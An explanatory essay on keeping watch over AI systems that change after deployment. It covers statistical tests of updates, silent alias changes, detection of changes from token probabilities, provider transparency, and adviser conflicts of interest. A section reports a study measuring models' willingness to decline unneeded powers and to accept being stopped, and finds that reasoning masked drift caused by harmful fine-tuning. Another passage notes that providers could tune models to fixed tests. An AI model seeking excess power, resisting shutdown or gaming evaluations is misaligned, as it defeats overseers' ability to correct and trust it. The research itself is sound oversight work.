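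$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.10)}{(0.95 - 0.90)^2} \approx 431$$

claims per version. A slightly more exact formula gives 435, or 870 claims in total. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many, because the difference is squared.

She can usually manage with fewer if both versions judge the same claims. With separate samples, one version may do worse only because it happened to get harder claims. With the same claims, this source of chance disappears, and only the claims on which the versions disagree affect the comparison. Suppose 6% of claims go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, so accuracy still falls by five points. She then needs about

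$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.07 - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 212$$

claims, each judged by both versions. The saving depends on the versions making mostly the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 14% of claims and she would need as many claims per version as before.

Testing on the same claims also saves her much of the work of finding the right answers. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the claim doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. She only has to investigate the 7% they disagree on, about 15 of the 212.

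This requires the old version's decisions, which the officer can't get once the vendor has replaced that version. She should therefore save the assistant's decisions on a fixed set of claims while everything is working. *Test Before You Deploy* also recommends blocking any update that fails a set of tests and having a person review the failure before anyone adopts the new version. The officer can do this only if the vendor lets her stay on the old version while she tests the new one.

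### One model name, two months apart

Some model names don't refer to a fixed version. OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest is an *alias*, a name that stays the same even if the company changes which fixed version, or *snapshot*, it points to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared results under this name from August and October 2025.

The test measured how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns, each starting from a different prompt. GPT-5 graded the replies for four kinds of good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. In August, the tested model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, it showed roughly ten times as much good behaviour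 as bad.

The August results came from an earlier benchmark, Spiral-Bench, which Kirgis and colleagues cut down to the 14 prompts they used themselves. A difference between the two rounds of testing could therefore explain part of the reversal. But ChatGPT-4o, tested in both rounds under its own alias, behaved about the same in August and October, so a change in the model or its surroundings seems much more likely. The sample was small, and the comparison didn't include repeated runs on the same day to show how much the results vary by chance, but a reversal this large is still hard to attribute to chance.

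Kirgis and colleagues conclude that testing is nearly pointless if a model's behaviour can differ dramatically the next day. This seems too strong, because the results for ChatGPT-4o held up for two months. It would be fairer to say that a result under an alias needs a date and may become outdated without warning. In this case the model improved, so someone relying on the August results in October would have trusted it too little.

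The study also found that the system around the model matters. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the ordinary chat window as through the *API*, the connection programmers use. According to OpenAI's documentation, both should reflect the same model. Researchers usually test through the API because it is easier to automate, so their results may not match what people see in the chat window. If the payroll vendor tests its model without the instructions and filters in the officer's version, its figures may not apply to her assistant either.

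Testing a system only twice can't show when it changed, or whether it changed all at once. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores month by month and found that they changed in steps. On one reading test, the score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. More frequent testing would show more precisely when such steps happen, but running hundreds of questions every hour is expensive.

### Checking for changes every hour

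Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper signal. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before it chooses each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers let customers see the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, which are sensitive to small changes in the model. The method works as follows:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
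2. Record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, usually between five and 20 of them.
3. Repeat, and average the results for each token.
4. Do the same later and measure how far the averages have moved.

The distance between the two sets of results is

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{ before}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{ after}}\right|$$

where *k* is the number of different tokens recorded and each *a* is a token's average log probability. The averaging is necessary because the numbers vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model. A provider processes many customers' requests together and spreads them over different machines, and both affect the calculation. To find out whether *S* is larger than this noise would produce, the researchers mix the two sets of results, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a distance at least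 as large.

In its first trial, on five small open models altered for the test, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks on one model would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that examine the model's written answers.

The researchers then monitored 189 *endpoints*, each a particular model from a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. For these real services, they used a strict rule that raised an alarm only when the distance between one set of 24 responses and the next was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. All but three involved models whose parameters anyone can download. Each provider runs its own copy of such a model and can alter it, even though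 users might expect it to stay the same.

The 37 changes are only suspected because the researchers had no independent record of updates to compare them with. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether providers' public documentation could supply one. The strict rule may also have missed smaller changes, so the lack of detected changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints doesn't prove that nothing changed there.

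An alarm doesn't show whether a change matters to users, whether it came from a new model or a new graphics processor, or whether a new model is better or worse. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attributed to a superficial change in how the system divides text into tokens. The method can also miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as a setting that makes long answers shorter. And it can't detect a new overtime agreement or a new night ward, because neither affects how the model responds to the letter "x". An alarm would give the payroll officer a reason to rerun her saved claims.

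The method works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. When the researchers checked OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach revealed them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by looking for prompts on which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. Even at the setting with the least randomness, the model sometimes answers such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other. A small change to the model breaks the tie, so one of the answers disappears, and an outsider can see this from the text alone. Chauvin and colleagues tried their method on 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them.

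### Measuring a change in behaviour

Learning whether a change matters requires testing what the system does, and the test itself needs checking. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) treats a behavioural test like a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading for the same object and the right reading for a known weight.

The test covers three tendencies: whether a model declines resources and powers it doesn't need for its task, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. It has 30 questions on each of the first two, in six wordings, and 35 on the third. A separate model classifies the answers. Kaplan tested two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't.

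The first step was a *null test*, in which the same version answers every question twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. For the questions about resources and powers, Kaplan ran this test on 40 versions and arrangements of the two models. The two measurements typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance at the 5% level. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers rather than mistakes in classifying them, so adding questions would improve the test more than improving the classifier would.

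The null test also shows how large a change would go unnoticed. With reasoning on, the test of Qwen on resources and powers could detect a shift of about three points. With reasoning off, and for Llama, the shift had to be between 6.5 and 11 points to be detected. Some published comparisons concern much smaller differences. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% rate of bad answers from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Answers to reworded versions of the same question aren't independent, just as the officer learns less from 50 claims by one nurse about the same shift pattern than from 50 claims by different people.

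In the second step, Kaplan caused drift of known strength by giving the models further training, called *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, because even harmless fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. The officer could check her own test similarly by telling a copy of the assistant to ignore the rule on night shifts and seeing whether its score falls.

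The third step was to run the same versions of Qwen with reasoning on and off. The table's middle columns show the percentage-point change in how often the model declined unneeded resources and powers. The last two columns show how often it gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change, reasoning on | Change, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
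|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

A model trained on answers that were three-quarters harmful was indistinguishable from one trained only on correct answers when reasoning was on, but 30 points worse when it was off. Measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily as the harmful share grew, which supports the view that the training had changed the model all along. Llama, which has no reasoning to switch off, got 31 points worse when all its training answers were harmful.

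There is little sign that the model's reasoning was deceptive, although Kaplan describes it as hiding the shift. The written reasoning was acceptable about as often as the answers, and the model rarely reached a bad position in its reasoning and then gave a good answer. In a separate experiment, only about 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift at 75% from 21 points to five. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may instead give the original safety training a chance to take effect. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

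The study is a preprint by one author. It covers only two small open models, so it can't show whether reasoning masks drift as well in larger ones. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately and did not test any provider's real updates, so the study also can't show how often an ordinary update causes a shift like this. Most of the training mixtures had only one training run. The contrast at 75% is more reliable, because it is far larger than the noise and a second training run with reasoning on gave a similar result.

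The model behaved well with reasoning on, so a test in that setting would describe it correctly. The risk is that the setting changes afterwards, because companies often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. If the payroll vendor did this during the busy last week of the month, the officer's test results might no longer apply, even though the model and its instructions were the same. She needs to record the reasoning setting with each result and, if the vendor allows it, test the assistant both ways.

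## Who can see that a system has changed?

The payroll officer's vendor may build its assistant on another company's language model, which may run on a third company's servers. Any of the three can change what she gets. Whether she finds out depends on what they publish and on how well people notice changes in an adviser they use every day.

### One name, ten releases

A provider can at any time point an alias, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, to a different snapshot (a fixed version of the model). This is convenient for a vendor that writes the alias into its software, because it gets each new version without changing any code. But because the name stays the same, the officer can't tell from it whether the version she tested is still the one she is using.

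The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the name deepseek-chat in May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall count ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. In April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that the name would point to a model called V4-Flash until 24 July and then stop working. A program that requested deepseek-chat throughout could therefore have used many different models.

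DeepSeek listed these releases in a public change log, so they weren't *silent updates*, changes that a provider doesn't publicly disclose with a version and date. Other companies also document some of their aliases. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, records that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. A host can avoid the problem by putting the version in the name, as Google Cloud does with deepseek-v3.1-maas, which its *DeepSeek-V3.1* page lists with a release date. But the payroll officer probably never sees the model name her vendor's software requests, and a change log entry helps her only if the vendor reads it and tells her.

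The same model name can also refer to different versions in different products. When DeepSeek repeated the final stage of V4-Flash's training, it upgraded the model in its API but left the one in its app and website unchanged. Someone testing the app would not have detected the change in the API.

### What outsiders can confirm

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosts that run other companies' models. They used only evidence available to any outsider, such as documentation, terms of service and ordinary API responses. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

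| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety test results given as figures | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can keep using | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit independent benchmarking | 3 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
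| A way to confirm that the system served is the one tested | 0 |

Most providers publish version names and most publish safety results, but outsiders can't connect the two. This is true even of GPT-5, which OpenAI documented thoroughly. Its 40-page safety report, called a system card, gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Programmers request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't identify which snapshot produced the results, so an auditor repeating the tests would have to guess. Even if the auditor guessed correctly, today's instructions and filters might not match those in the original tests, and the model name in an API response is only the provider's own claim.

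Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating danger, but it means not every figure describes the model customers use. Customers also can't independently confirm that they are getting the snapshot named in the card.

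The host Replicate shows that providers could offer more. It labels each version with a *content hash*, a string of characters calculated from the version's contents that changes if the contents change. Older versions remain available under their own hashes, so someone who records the hash during a test can request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that the missing link is technically possible. They are probably right, although a customer who can't calculate the hash herself still relies on the host to run the version that the hash identifies.

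Contracts can also discourage outside checks. Six of the nine providers either explicitly restrict benchmarking or ban uses that compete with their products, which could be read to include benchmarking. Cohere earned the highest share of the points available to it, yet its terms prohibit benchmarking. A ban on competing uses is unlikely to stop a payroll officer from testing her own assistant, but it may worry a researcher who wants to publish a comparison.

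One person assigned all the scores. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them, but didn't score the providers independently. A score of zero means public evidence was missing, so a provider may know which snapshot it tested but not have published it. Outsiders can use statistical probes to detect that something has changed, but not to find out whether anyone has tested the new version for safety.

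### When should a provider have to disclose a change?

Many AI rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining how large a change must be to qualify. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What activates it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
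| Behaviour | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts drift beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the instructions, filters, routing, tools, computing budget or another part of the system | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger covers changes that tests can miss. If a provider shortened the model's reasoning to save money, it would have to disclose the change even if benchmark scores stayed the same. Kaplan's experiments showed how much a reasoning setting can matter.

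A provider that knows the fixed prompts could optimise for them, keeping those answers steady while the model drifts on everything else. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this problem and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, which would reduce it but not remove it. The component trigger is harder to game in this way because it depends on what the company did rather than on a score. But it relies on the company to keep an honest log, and it could produce more notices than people would read.

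The proposal also doesn't specify the thresholds. If they are too strict, ordinary randomness will trigger them, and if they are too loose, a fall in accuracy on night shifts could go undetected when averaged with results from thousands of unrelated prompts. A disclosure by the model's provider would reach the payroll officer only if her vendor had to pass it on.

### Updates that raise accuracy and lower results

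Even an honest announcement that accuracy has improved may leave out what the officer needs to know. Over time she learns which claims the assistant gets wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with an online game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019).

Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. A player who accepted a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and one who accepted a wrong recommendation lost 16 cents. Players could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting everything earned nothing on average:

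$$0.80 \times 4 - 0.20 \times 16 = 0$$

To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. After 75 of the 150 objects, some players got an update that made Marvin 85% accurate. For one group, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only small blue squares. For another group, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

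The update without new errors improved players' results. The one with new errors left them worse off than players who had no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose a player knows exactly which 20 objects in every 100 Marvin gets wrong, so she accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. After the update Marvin makes only 15 errors, but all of them fall among the 80 objects she trusts. If she doesn't change her habits, she now earns

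$$65 \times 4 - 15 \times 16 = 20 \text{ cents}$$

Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a *compatibility score*:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. The extreme case scores 65/80, about 0.81. The score treats all new errors alike, although an error on a claim the officer always checks does much less harm than one on a claim she has learned to trust. The paper also defines compatibility with a particular user, which requires only that the new version stays correct wherever she rightly trusted the old one, but a vendor with thousands of customers can hardly test this for each of them.

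The researchers also simulated updates for models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained each model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacements performed better in all six comparisons, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Updates to established products may be less disruptive, since a model trained on only 200 examples probably gets many cases right by luck.

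Developers can reduce the disruption by penalizing the new version during training for errors the old version didn't make. In the simulations, a moderate penalty improved compatibility and lowered accuracy only a little, while a strong one lowered accuracy more. The payroll officer can't add this penalty herself, but she can ask the vendor which kinds of claim the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

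### Do people notice?

The players in Bansal and colleagues' game learned the result of every decision, so they could discover the new errors. The 252 participants in *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) had less information. They used facial recognition to look for matches for portraits from the American Civil War. Each person made eight searches, and each search used either a 2017 model or a much better 2021 model, chosen at random. After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search.

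They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't. This happened even though the old model returned 378 possible matches on average, the new one returned 20, and the comparison screen showed the number of matches for each search.

Participants still rated the new model as more accurate than the old one, at 34 compared with 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. They seem to have noticed when a search went well but not known whether the model or the photograph was responsible, because most searches used a new photograph. The payroll officer has the same difficulty, since a bad month could come from a new model or from harder claims.

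Participants had only eight searches to get to know the models, and long experience might make a change easier to spot. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users of a Civil War photo site to compare the two models over two weeks. These users knew which model was which and could switch between them. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for 19. Although they knew the model had changed, they formed conflicting theories about how. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time, and another suspected the new model could read writing on the photographs.

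In both studies the update was an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied updates that could also make a system worse, and warned all 280 participants of this. The participants watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. The system then updated the agent, and most participants could keep the update or go back to the old agent. This happened five times.

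Some participants compared the old and new agents on the board they had just corrected. Others compared them on a board chosen because the two agents' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, the first group chose the old agent only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for the second group.

Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. That may be part of the explanation, but the demonstration could also mislead people. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent's performance on the corrected board, but only 65% improved it across all 18 boards. Some updates therefore probably looked better on the board people saw but did worse elsewhere, so adopting them was a reasonable mistake. Participants were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of demonstration, so their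 satisfaction did not indicate which one helped them choose.

The same thing could happen in payroll. If the officer reports that the assistant got a nurse's night claim wrong, the vendor may fix the error and show the officer that the claim now comes out right. She would still learn little about how the fix affected other claims. She would learn more from seeing the claims on which the old and new versions disagree.

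Neither experiment followed people who used one system for months while it silently got worse. Such users would probably be slow to react, given that people in the experiments by Biswas and colleagues rarely changed their estimate of an AI's accuracy.

### Human colleagues change too

An experienced payroll clerk may become careless when he is unhappy at work, or keep applying last year's overtime agreement. Besides checking his decisions, his colleagues may see that he is tired or hear him complain about the new agreement, and they can ask whether he has changed how he handles night shifts. If he leaves, everyone sees that someone else is doing the job, and nobody credits the new clerk with the old one's record. When one AI model replaces another, an alias can hide the change by keeping the same name.

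The signs aren't always reliable. Colleagues can get used to a slow decline, or may notice it and be too polite to mention it. A clerk may not realise that his own standards have slipped.

A provider can keep an old snapshot of an AI system and run it beside the new one, whereas the officer can't ask last year's clerk, exactly as he was, to judge this year's claims. A change to a widely used model also affects many customers at once, so they can compare what they have observed. Both advantages depend on the provider keeping the old version available and giving customers a way to tell which version they are using.

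### Testing an update before adopting it

An organisation that relies on an AI system can *pin* it by requesting a named snapshot rather than an alias. The payroll officer's employer could require the vendor to pin the assistant, disclose which snapshot it uses and give notice before switching to another.

Pinning keeps the model fixed, but the system around it can still change or fail. Anthropic reported that routing errors in 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the API (cited in *Test Before You Deploy*). Providers also retire snapshots. GitHub (2025) retired DeepSeek-V3 from its model service and told users to move to a successor, DeepSeek-V3-0324. The retirement date can depend on the host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed the model until 10 September. Pinning therefore mainly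 gives an organisation time to test the next version.

The tests should use the organisation's own cases. Eyuboglu et al. (2024) describe the problem of a newspaper whose image recognition service gets worse on the kind of historic photographs that fill its archive. A provider's general benchmark could easily miss this decline. The payroll officer's test set should include enough claims involving night shifts, part-time contracts and other complications to report a separate result for each type.

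*Test Before You Deploy* recommends writing down the requirements before testing, with a separate threshold for each kind of risk. The officer might require the new version to block no more than 1% of valid claims, to judge at least 95% of night claims correctly, and to cite a real clause every time it blocks a claim. If the new version failed any one of these, the officer would hold the update back, however good the overall average was.

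The researchers tried this approach with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable between models, while tasks that required strictly formatted output changed more. An overall score could have hidden this difference. Code from one model passed every test on one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the model, but with so few runs the failure could easily have been chance. They chose their thresholds by intuition and don't yet know how to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough of what matters.

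The officer should rerun her test set whenever the vendor announces a change, and on a regular schedule, because some changes are unannounced. She needs to record the date, snapshot and settings each time. Keeping the claims private helps, since a vendor that has seen them could tune the assistant to pass. When the overtime agreement changes, she must correct the expected answers and add claims that test the new rules.

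If the vendor switches everyone to a new version at once, she can't delay the switch, but she can run the test on the first day and check more claims by hand until she has the results.

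## Whose interests shape an adviser's advice?

Tests can show the payroll officer which claims the assistant gets wrong, but not whether anyone profits from the errors. If the vendor earns a share of every claim the assistant blocks, the vendor has little reason to fix a fault that blocks too many. Economists studied advisers with their own interests long before AI assistants existed. Most of the remedies they describe change what the adviser stands to gain or lose, which is harder to do with a machine.

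### Delegating to someone who knows more

When one person (the *principal*) gives work to another (the *agent*), the agent usually knows things that the principal doesn't. Economists call it a *principal-agent problem* when the agent may use this knowledge at the principal's expense. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe its two standard forms. *Hidden information* exists before the deal, as when the seller of a used car knows it is faulty. *Hidden action* arises after the deal, as when an employee skimps on effort that nobody can see. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, adds *non-verifiability*, where both sides know what happened but can't prove it to a court.

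A payroll vendor has hidden information if it knows its assistant handles night shifts poorly and doesn't say so. Later shortening the assistant's reasoning to save money would be a hidden action.

A bonus can sometimes solve the problem of hidden action. In an example by Rauba and colleagues, a mine owner can't see whether her worker digs hard. Hard work yields $2,000 of gold two times in three and $500 otherwise, and slacking reverses the odds. On a fixed wage the worker slacks, because effort costs him something and earns him nothing. He has no other job to go to, so the owner sets the wage at zero and expects to make

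$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2000 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 500 = \$1{,}000$$

A bonus of $100 for each large find is enough to make hard work worth his while. The owner now expects

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times (2000 - 100) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 500 \approx \$1{,}433$$

She still can't see how hard he digs, but she can see the gold, and she pays for that.

### Services that buyers can't judge afterwards

Buyers of many services can't tell, even afterwards, whether they got what they needed. Economists call these services *credence goods*. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that people can inspect clothes before buying them and judge wine by drinking it. But a driver whose car runs again after the garage replaces the engine can't tell whether the car only needed oil.

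*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a mechanic can cheat a driver. The mechanic can do too little (*undertreatment*), do more than the car needs (*overtreatment*), or do a small job and bill for a large one (*overcharging*). The driver notices only undertreatment, because the car still won't start.

In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. This gap is what one would expect if surgeons overtreat patients who can't question them, though doctors' families may also be healthier or warier of surgery.

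The two most important protections are *liability* and *verifiability*. Liability prevents the expert from undertreating the customer. Verifiability lets the customer prove which treatment he received, for example because the mechanic hands over the old part. Each combination leaves the expert with a different temptation, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer work out which prices would remove it.

| Protection | What the mechanic is tempted to do | Prices that remove the temptation |
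|---|---|---|
| Liability only | Do the small job and bill for the large one | One price for any repair |
| Verifiability only | Do whichever job has the larger profit margin | The same margin on every job |
| Both | Do the large job when the small one would do | A margin on the small job at least as big as on the large one |
| Neither | Do the small job every time and bill for the large one | None |

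A mechanic who makes £50 on an oil change and £300 on a new engine has a reason to tell every customer they need the engine. She has no reason to lie if she makes £50 on either job. Without either protection, customers expect to be cheated and stop coming unless a working car is worth a great deal to them. These results assume that customers are alike and stay with the first expert they consult.

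The pricing rules apply to the vendor's contract. With a fee for each blocked claim, the vendor earns a larger margin when the assistant blocks a claim than when it lets one through. A flat monthly fee removes that bias but gives the vendor a reason to prefer quick checks, because thorough ones use more computing and earn it nothing extra. The flat fee is therefore safe only if the vendor has to pay for mistakes or the officer can verify that the assistant opened the clock records.

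Both protections are weaker in practice than in the model. A repaired car may break down for an unrelated reason, and a patient under anaesthetic can't watch the operation. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think the Hippocratic Oath and doctors' own motivation can replace liability reasonably well for individual doctors, but not for profit-seeking institutions, which AI vendors normally are.

### What a biased adviser can still say

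Suppose a ward manager tells the payroll officer what share of the hospital's overtime budget her ward needs. The true share could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The officer wants to grant exactly that share, and the manager wants 0.05 more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the share she wants. The officer knows about the manager's bias but can't check what she says.

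If the officer took exact figures at face value, the manager would add 0.05. An officer who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the manager would add 0.10, and so on, which means no exact figure is believable. But Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a vague statement can be. In *equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the truth. With a bias of 0.05, the manager can use at most three ranges.

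| Manager's message | Ward's true need | Officer grants |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The officer grants the midpoint of each range, which is her best guess of what the manager needs. Each boundary must fall where the manager is indifferent between two messages. A manager who needs 0.133, the first boundary, wants 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300. A manager who needs 0.10 wants 0.15, which is closer to 0.067 than to 0.300, so she truthfully says "low".

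For any bias *b*, the same condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*:

$$a_{i+1} - a_i = (a_i - a_{i-1}) + 4b$$

where the *a*'s are the boundaries. With *b* = 0.05 the ranges grow by 0.2 each time. If the first has length *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 0.2) + (*x* + 0.4) = 1, so *x* is 0.133. A fourth range would make *x* negative. Even two ranges are possible only if *b* is below 1/4. At 1/4 or more, nothing the manager says can tell the officer anything.

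| Manager's bias | Most messages possible | Officer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An exact figure | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which says nothing | 0.29 |

The typical error here, the square root of the average squared error, is about two and a half times the bias when the bias is 0.05. The officer knows the bias, but subtracting it would change what the manager says. Vague messages remain credible because the manager can exaggerate only by naming a different range, which usually gets her much more than she wants. The officer can therefore correct for the bias on average but loses detail.

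The manager loses too. On average her ward gets exactly what it needs, with nothing extra, but any single grant may be far too large or too small. If she could prove her figures, her average loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025.

The model is restrictive in some ways, since it allows only one conversation and no checking. But three messages is the best case, and there is always another equilibrium in which the officer ignores everything the manager says.

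*Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) applies this theory to shopping and search sites, with the roles reversed so that the user speaks and the site decides. In its simplest example, a site earns a commission when it lists the more expensive of two pairs of headphones first, and loses something when a customer dislikes the results. The site does what the customer asks if that loss exceeds the commission. Otherwise, it lists the more expensive pair first however she words her request.

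### When disclosure backfires

The officer knew about the ward manager's bias, but clients often don't know about an adviser's. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make things worse.

In the experiment described in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, and a note told the estimators so. The other advisers earned more when the estimate was too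 high, and a note disclosed this to the estimators in only half of these groups.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
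| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than they did without disclosure, and that difference could be due to chance. Their errors grew significantly, and the fall in their earnings was borderline significant.

People tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average. An inflated suggestion was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. To avoid this problem, Cain ran a second experiment with 261 people, using four local houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they gained from accuracy, $236,000 with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. The same pattern appeared in every round.

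Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examine two reasons why advisers might behave like this. In *strategic exaggeration*, advisers expect clients to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate. In *moral licensing*, they feel less obliged to hold back once the client knows about the conflict.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe research in which disclosing a conflict of interest put pressure on people to follow advice they distrusted, because refusing it could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could decline out of the adviser's sight. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure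 that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the figure came from someone who wanted a high or low answer had no detectable effect.

According to Cain and Banker, later experiments found that disclosure reduced bias under some conditions. They cite Koch and Schmidt, who found this when clients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation; Church and Kuang, who found it when clients could punish bad advice; and Sah, who found it in medical settings, where professional norms put the patient first. Cain and Banker object that many of the advisers in these experiments knew the true answer, or a narrow range for it, so bad advice was plainly a lie. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug usually believes in it, and nobody can show otherwise.

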